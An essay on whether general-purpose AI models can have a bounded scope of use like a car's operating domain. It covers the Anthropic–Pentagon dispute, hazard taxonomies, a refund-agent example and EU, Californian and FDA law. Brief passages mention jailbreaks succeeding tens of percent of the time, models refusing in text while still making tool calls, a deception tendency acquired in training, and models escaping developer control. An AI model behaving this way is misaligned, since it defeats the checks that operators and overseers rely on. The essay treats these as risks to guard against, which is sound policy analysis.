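Anthropic gives different reasons for its two bans. In February Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. That is a claim about what the product can do, like a carmaker's exclusion of snow. He also argued that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The surveillance ban therefore withholds permission for something Claude might do very well.

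For weapons, "any lawful use" is an inadequate standard because a use can be lawful even if the model can't do it reliably. Removing a dry-weather limit from a shuttle contract wouldn't make the shuttle safe in the rain. But Anthropic's position would be stronger if the company said what level of reliability would be enough and let the customer check. Without a test that both sides accept, the Pentagon can't tell an engineering limit from a moral objection that the company has put in engineering terms.

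Testing Claude could not settle the argument over surveillance. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what the state may do to its citizens. That doesn't oblige every company to help, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier.

The court cases have mostly concerned the narrower question of what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had found the notice prompt and the chance to respond fair, and had held that the department acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not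 because of the company's views on regulation.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed one supporting the government.

Even an undisputed limit is of little use to a developer that cannot see what its customer is doing. The war with Iran began on 28 February, two days after Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed many children. The military was selecting targets with the help of Maven, a system that was made by the software company Palantir and reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei later said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If a human made the final decision, the strike would probably not have breached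 the ban on autonomous warfare. But Anthropic had no way to check for itself whether a human had, whereas Waymo could count its cars' stops during the San Francisco power cut.

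## Whether a general-purpose model can have a bounded domain

A carmaker can describe a system's operational design domain (ODD) by listing roads, speeds and weather, but a company that sells one model for coding, tutoring and legal research has no such short list. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the risk of such a model until someone picks a use for it.

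Each application brings its own hazards, and a general-purpose model has so many applications that Khlaaf calls the assessment of its risk "intractable". Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving aircraft in general. Khlaaf would have AI assessors assess a model separately for each intended use, instead of waiting for a way to test it on every conceivable task.

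Khlaaf also separates safety from doing what the designers intended. An automated car may be required to be in the right lane before a turn. A safety requirement would add that it must not force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve sharply while it gets there. A car could meet the first requirement and fail the second, and a model could likewise follow its instructions perfectly and still be unsafe. The AI Now Institute (2025) later argued more broadly that AI companies had replaced traditional safety methods with ill-defined ones, and that this had helped to speed up military adoption.

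### Five categories and one hazard

Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories, each with a list of sub-categories that an organisation can extend:

- The application or domain is the field of use, such as law, health or journalism.
- Users and agents are all the people involved, including those whose data trained the model. If a human reviews the output, the assessor has to state what that person is there to do, such as correct mistakes or take responsibility for them.
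- The vector is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code or the user interface.
- Protected characteristics include race, age and disability, because Khlaaf expects most harms to fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- Assets are what the organisation could lose, including data, money and staff.

The assessor keeps the application fixed, goes through the other categories and lists every hazard that their combinations suggest. One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns a program that classifies photographs of skin.

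| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Someone uses the skin cancer classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| User | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The program misses a cancer or calls it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

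The risk index combines severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, with frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). So 2B means a critical hazard that will probably occur. Khlaaf leaves the column for remedies blank, but a developer might add photographs of darker skin to the training data and recalculate the index. If the errors became remote, the index would fall to 2D. The severity would stay the same because each missed cancer would be just as dangerous.

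The likelihood letter is the weak part of the index. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods to later research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The search for hazards is also long. Even with the application fixed, Khlaaf's baseline lists contain eight kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which make 1,064 combinations, not counting vectors. Most would contain no hazard, but the assessor is supposed to consider them all.

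These categories prompt an assessor to look for hazards, whereas the attributes of a driving ODD are conditions that the software can test while the car is moving. The table lists "race", but the classifier does not enforce it as a limit. For it to become one, the developer would have to state which skin tones the tests covered, and the clinic would have to turn other patients away or send them to a doctor. This narrower domain would exclude people because of their skin tone, whereas a carmaker that excludes snow inconveniences drivers for a few weeks.

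### What a model cannot measure

A car can measure rain and its own speed, but a model often lacks the information that determines whether a use is allowed, such as whether the owner has permitted a security test. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which can read like an ordinary message about a project deadline. The harm is in the page it links to, which is not part of the model's input. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes such an email would be to make it refuse to write any emails.

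A better sensor would reduce a car's mistakes about rain, but better judgement cannot give a model facts it never receives. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that their claim is too broad and that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting.

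A company that hosts a model can also review an account's history, and may be able to infer a purpose from hundreds of requests that it could not infer from any one of them. The company can then suspend the account, but the model may already have answered many of those requests. Similarly, if a car's ODD excludes snow, a system that detects snow only after an hour of driving through it does not keep the car within that ODD.

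Some dangers do not depend on the declared use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act puts these in a separate category. A system that evaluates job candidates is "high-risk" because of its use, while the general-purpose model underneath it may carry "systemic risk" because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended. Keeping a car on the motorway prevents it from hitting a child outside a school, but a model sold only for tutoring may still be able to help someone attack a computer network.

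Many harms also occur inside the permitted scope. Khlaaf's classifier misses cancers even when used as its developer intended, and Waymo's cars made mistakes around school buses inside their declared domain. An assessor can use a declared domain to decide where to look for evidence of safety, but someone still has to produce that evidence.

Limits on use are hardest to enforce when a developer releases a model's weights. The developer's filters, account checks and limits on tools all run in software around the model, and someone who downloads the weights can leave that software out. A strict licence for DeepSeek-R1 would have given DeepSeek grounds to sue the violators it could find, but would not have kept people from using the model outside its terms.

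### Bounding the product instead

These objections are much stronger against a domain for a model than against a domain for a product built on one. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the safety of a system in its setting and "upstream" for work on a model's general abilities. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail residents, while in a factory the most important control for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they work on it.

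McDermid and colleagues know from experience how hard it is to assess a component without knowing where it will be used. One of them advised on a motor for electric vehicles. A car might have one motor on the back axle, one for each wheel or some other arrangement, and analysts who did not know which arrangement would be used had to consider them all. A language model could be used in far more settings than a motor.

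They would still keep the upstream work. Their safety case has separate modules for the general-purpose model, any model trained for a specific purpose, the whole system and the ethics of using it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) similarly requires attention to context for both narrow and general models. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get round a model's safeguards may succeed tens of percent of the time, while safety engineers often aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on what the product lets the model do.

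Ordinary software can also check some attributes of a product without guessing anyone's purpose. These include which account has signed in, which tools the model may call, what permissions each tool carries, how many steps the model has taken since a person last looked, and how much money it has spent.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 80 benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) gave the agent verifiable rules that applied across its tasks. Five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a specific job did, compared with none of the 55 for general-purpose agents.

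The researchers then examined three sets of rules, for customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of those, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The rest concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and what counts as an explicit request. The enforceable share was lowest for the medical rules, at 34 of 57, but these rules are weaker evidence because the researchers had a language model write them.

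In the customer service test, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Fixed checks can block every violation they cover. Agents completed at least as many tasks with these checks as without them, perhaps because a blocked agent gets a clear error message and can try something else.

The checks need to apply to tool calls, because a model can refuse a request in its text and still make the call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models and found 219 such cases even though the prompt had stressed safety. Nearly half were in legal settings. Instructions don't create a reliable boundary either. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that models with a narrow assignment often accept requests outside it.

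### A refund agent

One rule Hong and colleagues mention is "refunds above $50 require approval". A shop could build a whole domain around this rule. The other limits in the table are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Limit | Where the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Has signed in and placed the order | Login and order records |
| Order | Arrived within the past 30 days | Order records |
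| Amount | No more than $50 in refunds per order | Payment records |
| Daily total | No more than $2,000 in refunds, all customers together | Payment records |
| Tools | Look up an order, refund the original card, write to the customer, pass the case to staff | The agent's permissions |
| Autonomy | No more than ten tool calls before a person looks at the case | A counter outside the model |

The limits on tools need no test, because the agent has no others. The rest form a specification like that of a driving ODD, which has to be true before any money moves:

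> Spec = (customer placed the order) and (days since delivery ≤ 30) and (already refunded on the order + new refund ≤ 50) and (refunded today + new refund ≤ 2,000) and (tool calls ≤ 10)

Suppose a customer asks for $35 back on a broken lamp, and the shop has already refunded $20 on the same order. The total would be $55, which exceeds the specification's $50 limit, so the payment service rejects the refund regardless of what the customer typed or the model concluded. Exceeding the limit is the exit condition, and it triggers the fallback. The agent loses its refund tool for the rest of the conversation and passes the case to staff, and the customer gets a fixed message explaining that a person will decide. If the limit applied only to each new request, the service would allow the $35, and a customer could collect far more than $50 through repeated small requests.

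Simultaneous conversations create another problem. If the shop has refunded $1,980 today, two agents could each check that a $20 refund would bring the total to exactly $2,000, and pay it. The shop would have refunded $2,020. To prevent this, the payment service has to reserve the money in the same step as the check.

The fallback also needs enough staff, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. For example, if customers had to wait more than four hours for a decision, the shop could restrict the agent to answering questions until the queue cleared.

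As long as the checks and records work, wrongful refunds cannot cost the shop more than $2,000 a day, even if customers fool the model every time. An inspector could test the boundary with refunds of $50.00 and $50.01. But the domain doesn't limit how often the agent makes mistakes inside it. The agent may refund a lamp that isn't broken or turn down a good claim. It could also promise a customer $500 in a message, since the limits apply only to payments. The shop could prevent that by using fixed wording for any message about money.

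The domain would become much harder to define if the shop gave the agent a web browser, because this one tool would let the agent do almost anything a person can do online. The shop could limit the agent to certain websites and buttons, but that would in effect make it narrow again.

### Contracts between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general design with three layers of checks. Under each layer's contract, if an assumption about its inputs holds, the layer guarantees, with a stated probability, that its output has a certain property. That guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

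Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if anyone needs it. A language model turns the request into a plan.

The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules before the robot moves. For example, it would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer checks current conditions against the ODD, which here includes permissions and privacy as well as light and obstacles. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The functional layer controls movement, stopping the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limiting the force of its arm.

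The operational layer also sets an "autonomy envelope", which consists of a level of autonomy, a list of permitted actions and tools, and a limit on how long the robot may continue before a checkpoint. The refund agent's tool list and ten-call limit are simple versions of the last two.

Suppose the three layers keep their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. They then fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of runs, so at most 23% of runs can contain a failure. This gives a minimum probability that the whole system is safe:

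> 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the minimum falls to 0.62. Raising both of the other layers to 0.99 would raise it only to 0.73, so a developer cannot make up for one bad layer by perfecting the others.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a higher figure, 0.83, which adds back the runs in which two layers fail together. They call this a lower bound as well, but their exact calculation from the same figures gives a lower value, 0.826. The formula for 0.83 in effect counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. An assessor who knows only how often each layer fails should use 0.77.

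All these probabilities are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply. A developer who replaces the model has to estimate the probabilities again. Layers that rely on the same language model may also fail together. McDermid and colleagues see this danger in any scheme that relies on one AI system for assurance about another.

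A minimum of 77% would be far too low for a robot among frail people. The refund agent's spending cap avoids this problem because ordinary code enforces it, so nobody has to estimate how often the model stays within it. But code cannot check everything in the care home. A person or a model has to interpret what the caregiver meant by "if needed", and a measured probability may be the best available assurance for that.

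### Regulating by capability

Even if every product had a well-defined domain, the underlying model could still be dangerous. If it can write effective malware, one carelessly built product or one stolen copy is enough to give attackers that ability. A regulator who tests the model before release covers every product built on it and doesn't have to predict what customers will do. Companies that buy access to a model are also badly placed to detect a tendency to deceive that it picked up in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept this last point in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, although they favour a different approach.

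The EU already regulates partly in this way. Its AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The United States has moved towards testing for a specific ability. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an executive order of June 2026 requires security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for oversight. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". In June the government briefly barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) thought might preview how the government would regulate AI.

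It is hard to choose what to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the amount of computing used in training has become a poor guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, partly because it took longer to produce each answer. Its training would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month.

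A rule could refer directly to a model's dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A government can avoid some of this problem by running its own tests, if it can hire people who know what to test for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports that critics also argue that restrictions on models hold back useful products while preventing little harm, and it finds many of these criticisms compelling.

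### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer itself the main subject of regulation. Their sample rules apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

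Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with any one model's properties. A foreign government might steal a developer's unpublished algorithm, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also own one model that is good at acting independently and a weaker one that knows a lot about pathogens, and the two could be more dangerous together than either alone. Rules for companies also remove the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it found in any of its systems.

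Their objection to regulating uses also applies to Khlaaf's proposal if governments make it compulsory. A Texas bill would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A literal reading might have covered an employer who posted a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post. Millions of harmless uses could need paperwork, and some companies would give up on AI to avoid it.

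That is a good argument against broad legal definitions. It is less persuasive against assessing each use, because the effort each assessment takes can depend on the stakes. The shop's refund agent needs about a page of limits, and a social media post needs none.

Rules for companies also have gaps. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, although courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller firms, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

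They also leave out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and do not want their approach to be the only one. A shop that uses an AI agent to issue refunds would not spend $1 billion on AI research. An inspector could find that the shop's model supplier has excellent security and management and still not know whether the agent refunds the right customers.

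## What legal effect a developer's stated scope has

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's description of its product can decide whether the product counts as "high-risk" and so falls under the Act's heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses that the Act lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Act makes some exceptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

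A provider that intends its system to rank job candidates must therefore manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and check that it conforms to the Act. If the provider intends the same software only for summarising meetings, it has none of these duties.

The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that decision. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity check itself. So even for high-risk systems, the process is closer to American self-certification of cars than to type approval.

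### The exemption of 2022

The Act's first draft, from 2021, sorted systems by use and barely covered products without a particular use. In 2022 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, added rules for general-purpose systems. If such a system could serve a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that the European Commission would adapt later. Under these rules, a system's "intended purpose" would include any high-risk use it might be put to.

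The Council also allowed an exemption for providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if they had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it.

In a white paper on the June 2022 version, OpenAI told the EU it believed it would qualify for the exemption. At the time it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, although it might let a customer use the model to draft job adverts. But it objected to the condition about expected misuse. A company that studied how people might misuse its system would then have reasons to expect misuse, and could lose an exemption it could have kept by not looking.

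OpenAI proposed to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, assessed the possibility of misuse from time to time and took reasonable measures against it. This would have corrected the incentive but removed the condition that customers be likely to respect the exclusion. A developer that knew thousands of recruiters were ignoring its ban could have stayed exempt if its countermeasures were reasonable.

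In 2023, the AI Now Institute and other critics called the exemption a loophole. They argued that a standard disclaimer would shift responsibility from rich developers to customers who lacked the resources and information to assess a model.

Later that year, a compromise in the Council of the EU took nearly the opposite approach. It would have required the provider of a general-purpose system to name the high-risk uses the system might serve if customers could use it directly in at least one high-risk scenario. The final Act contains neither rule. It regulates general-purpose models by capability and finished systems by intended purpose, but it doesn't settle what the intended purpose of a chatbot is when a company sells it for general use.

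### Paragraph 12

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, proposed in May 2026, authorities would determine a system's intended purpose from everything the provider has written about it, including contracts, terms of service, the usage policy, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses, and the system would be high-risk. This would apply particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

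A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The provider has to classify the system before selling it, and according to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can be high-risk even if nobody has yet used it in a high-risk way. A company also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a hiring tool into one program that extracts candidates' skills and another that scores them, because the draft treats connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

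The guidelines appear to be still in draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, covers the Commission's recent work on the Act but mentions no final version.

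### A chatbot and a recruiter

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot, and an employer uses it to rank job candidates. The table shows how the draft would apply to four things the company might have done. It covers only hiring, although a real chatbot would also have to avoid the other listed uses.

| What the developer does | High-risk because of hiring? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
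| Sells the chatbot for any task and never mentions hiring | Yes | Developer |
| Bans hiring decisions in its terms of service but advertises to recruiters | Yes | Developer |
| Allows hiring decisions if a qualified person reviews them | Probably | Developer |
| Bans hiring decisions in all its materials and promotes only other uses | No | Employer, for changing the purpose |

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow some use of their models in employment decisions, as long as a human reviews the result. The draft's general principles do not address conditional permission, but it is hard to call this an exclusion. Human review would help a developer meet the Act's oversight requirement, but the developer would still have the Act's other duties. OpenAI could more plausibly claim to have excluded hiring in 2022, when it refused to support that use at all.

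A developer that accepts the high-risk label also gains legal backing for its instructions, because anyone who uses a high-risk system professionally has a legal duty to follow them (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). If the instructions require a trained reviewer, an employer who skips the review breaks the Act as well as the contract, whereas an employer who ignores a ban on high-risk use that appears only in the developer's terms breaks just the contract.

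### The industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents large software companies, wants the Commission to revise paragraph 12. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that this paragraph and two related ones would effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose systems. Providers often explain a system's limits in contracts and product documents, and BSA wants authorities to take those limits into account when classifying the system. BSA thinks a system should not be classified as high-risk if its provider presents it as general-purpose and clearly states that it was not designed for particular high-risk uses.

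BSA also points out that a provider may be unable to see or control what its customers do. On its reading, a customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose has changed the system's purpose, and so should take over responsibility for the system.

abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, answers that the objection misreads the draft. The author, who sits on the Commission's advisory forum for the Act on behalf of a Portuguese technology cooperative, notes that being able to do a high-risk task does not make a system high-risk under paragraph 12. The provider must also have presented it as able to do anything and failed to fence off the high-risk uses. Developers already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons, so abeldantas rejects the suggestion that they cannot constrain them.

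The comparison with weapons goes too far. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually easy to recognise, but many requests that serve a high-risk use look harmless on their own, like the phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example. If a developer trained its chatbot to refuse to compare CVs, the chatbot would also refuse to help applicants improve their own.

Paragraph 12 requires only that the limits be clear and consistent, though, not that they prevent every excluded use. A company can control its own advertising even if it can't see its customers' work. A developer that wants to sell to recruiters has little ground to object when the Commission concludes that it intends them to use the product.

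BSA has a better point about the wording. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, yet under paragraph 12 foreseeability is a reason to count a use as within it. The two are consistent only if foreseeability matters for uses that the provider has failed to exclude properly, and the final version could say so. The examples of adequate contractual limits that BSA requests would also help, because developers can tell from the draft's general principles that a bare disclaimer is not enough, but not how much more they have to do.

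### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act determines when someone else takes over the provider's duties. A customer, distributor or other third party can become the provider in three ways:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

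BSA's argument relies on the last of these. It works only if the developer did not include hiring in the chatbot's original purpose, because otherwise an employer who uses it for hiring has not changed that purpose. Paragraph 12 therefore affects both whether anyone has to do the work and who has to do it.

If the developer has properly excluded hiring, an employer that uses the system for it anyway becomes the provider of a high-risk system built around a model it did not train. The employer needs technical documentation, but the developer holds much of the relevant information. The original provider of a repurposed system normally has to cooperate with the new provider and supply information and technical access. Article 25 lifts this duty if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An exclusion can therefore free the developer from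 the high-risk requirements and from having to help a customer who ignores it.

That is fair to a developer whose customer knowingly broke the rules, but hard on a small firm whose recruiter never read them. It also does not help the candidates, because the company now responsible for assessing the system is the one least able to do it. Teichmann notes that developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to give information to companies that build products on those models. How well those companies can assess their products depends heavily on how complete that information is.

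The case is clearer when a software firm builds a hiring product on someone else's model, because the firm decides what the product is for and is therefore the provider from the start. The shop with the refund agent would also be responsible for what it built, although refunds are not on the high-risk list.

### The postponed dates

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became applicable on 27 July, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The rules for the listed uses will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028.

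Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the requested standards, on quality management, only in October 2026. A provider that wanted to declare hiring as a purpose today would have few agreed methods for showing that its system was good enough.

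The Act also largely exempts systems that were on sale before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The draft guidelines set that date at 2 August 2026. BSA asked for 2 December 2027, to match the new timetable, which would extend the exemption to another 16 months of products. Chatbot developers often replace the underlying models, so many would probably lose the exemption anyway if an authority treats a new model as a significant change in design.

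The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and how the companies changed their practices in response. In an open letter, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing use and test results. The same complaint would apply to intended purpose, which the letter does not mention, because a provider's own description decides how an authority first classifies its system.

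### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to state what their models are for. It applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive of AI laws, requires them to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to give:

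- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any "generally applicable" restrictions or conditions on its use.

It must also include the developer's website and a way for people to contact the developer. A system card that contains all this is enough.

An outsider can check the languages and kinds of output, but the developer can describe the intended uses as vaguely as it likes. SB 53 does not require the developer to test whether the model performs well at those uses or to keep customers within them. Restrictions that a developer negotiates with one customer are not generally applicable, so Anthropic would probably not have to publish its contract terms with the Pentagon. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

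### A narrow ban on false statements

SB 53 bans some false statements, but the ban covers much less than the transparency report does. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework setting out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

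A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

A developer would break SB 53's ban on false statements if it published a claim, knowing it to be false, that its tests found no sign that the model could help make a nerve agent. The ban would not cover a knowingly false claim that the developer designed the model to assess job candidates and found it accurate, even if many candidates lost jobs because of it. The state could perhaps argue that a report with a false intended use is not the "compliant document" that the law requires, but the legislature wrote an explicit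 rule about false statements and left everyday uses out of it. Consumer law may cover false statements about those uses.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer large enough to be subject to it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish their intended uses, but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

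Large developers can also incur a penalty for breaking their own frameworks. This makes a company's own commitments legally binding, as an approved ODD does for a carmaker. But a developer may change its framework without approval. It must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification, and the state has no power to reject it.

The legal effect of a stated scope depends heavily on its wording, as an early allegation shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring certain safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence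 this one could. The phrase "highways and limited-access roads" in Tesla's manual was open to the same sort of dispute. An approval authority could have asked for clearer wording before release, whereas California's attorney general would have to argue about the wording in court afterwards.

### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws focus on severe harm, so they do little to help someone judge whether a model is suitable for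 tutoring or hiring.

Federal law could displace both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so pre-emption needs an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law conflicts with the state's. If SB 53 were pre-empted without a federal replacement, California would no longer require developers to publish a model's intended uses.

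### Intended use in medicine

American regulators have long dealt with companies that market a product for more than its official description covers. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules, a medical device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, but also from advertising, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

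In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband estimated users' blood pressure. Whoop said the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The agency answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a disclaimer did not change the feature's purpose. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, giving more latitude to wearables that estimate blood pressure purely for wellness. A feature can therefore become easier to sell because the regulator changes its position, even if the company's intent stays the same.

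Under both paragraph 12 and the FDA's rule, how a company sells its product can override its disclaimer. They differ on the legal effect of a company's knowledge of other uses. Since 2021 the FDA's rule has made clear that a company does not intend a new use of an authorised device solely because it knows that health professionals use it that way. The exception makes sense for doctors, who have training and a professional duty to the patient. A recruiter using a chatbot usually has neither, which is a reason to be wary of copying the exception into AI law, as BSA's position would in effect do.

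The greater difference is that the FDA reviews many devices before sale, for the use the company claims, and a company that wants to add a major new use generally has to return with more evidence. A company that has clearance for software to detect strokes in adults could not simply start advertising it for children. A broad claim requires more evidence and a narrow one restricts what the company can sell, so the company has reason to word its claim carefully. This is the closest existing parallel in AI to a reviewed ODD. It works because the FDA is assessing a product with a medical purpose, whereas SB 53 requires developers to state the purpose of a whole model and the EU leaves most providers of high-risk systems to assess their own systems.

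### When the state sets the limit

A government can also restrict a model regardless of what its developer has declared. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to briefly bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Export controls do not require the government to show that a company has broken or misstated its own rules.

The restriction limited who could use the model, not what they could use it for. A rule like that applies equally to a Canadian nurse planning hospital shifts and a foreign hacker, but not to an American hacker. California could restrict Waymo more precisely because the company's domain was already divided by road type, so the state could withdraw permission for freeways and still allow city streets. Developers of general-purpose models declare few such divisions, so a government that wants to act quickly can withdraw little except access to the model.

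## How far AI use stays within the stated scope

Developers have several ways to keep customers within a declared scope. They train the model to refuse certain requests. The company that builds a product on the model writes system instructions that give the model a particular job, and the model reads them before each conversation. Filters screen requests and answers, and account checks and bans control who can use the service.

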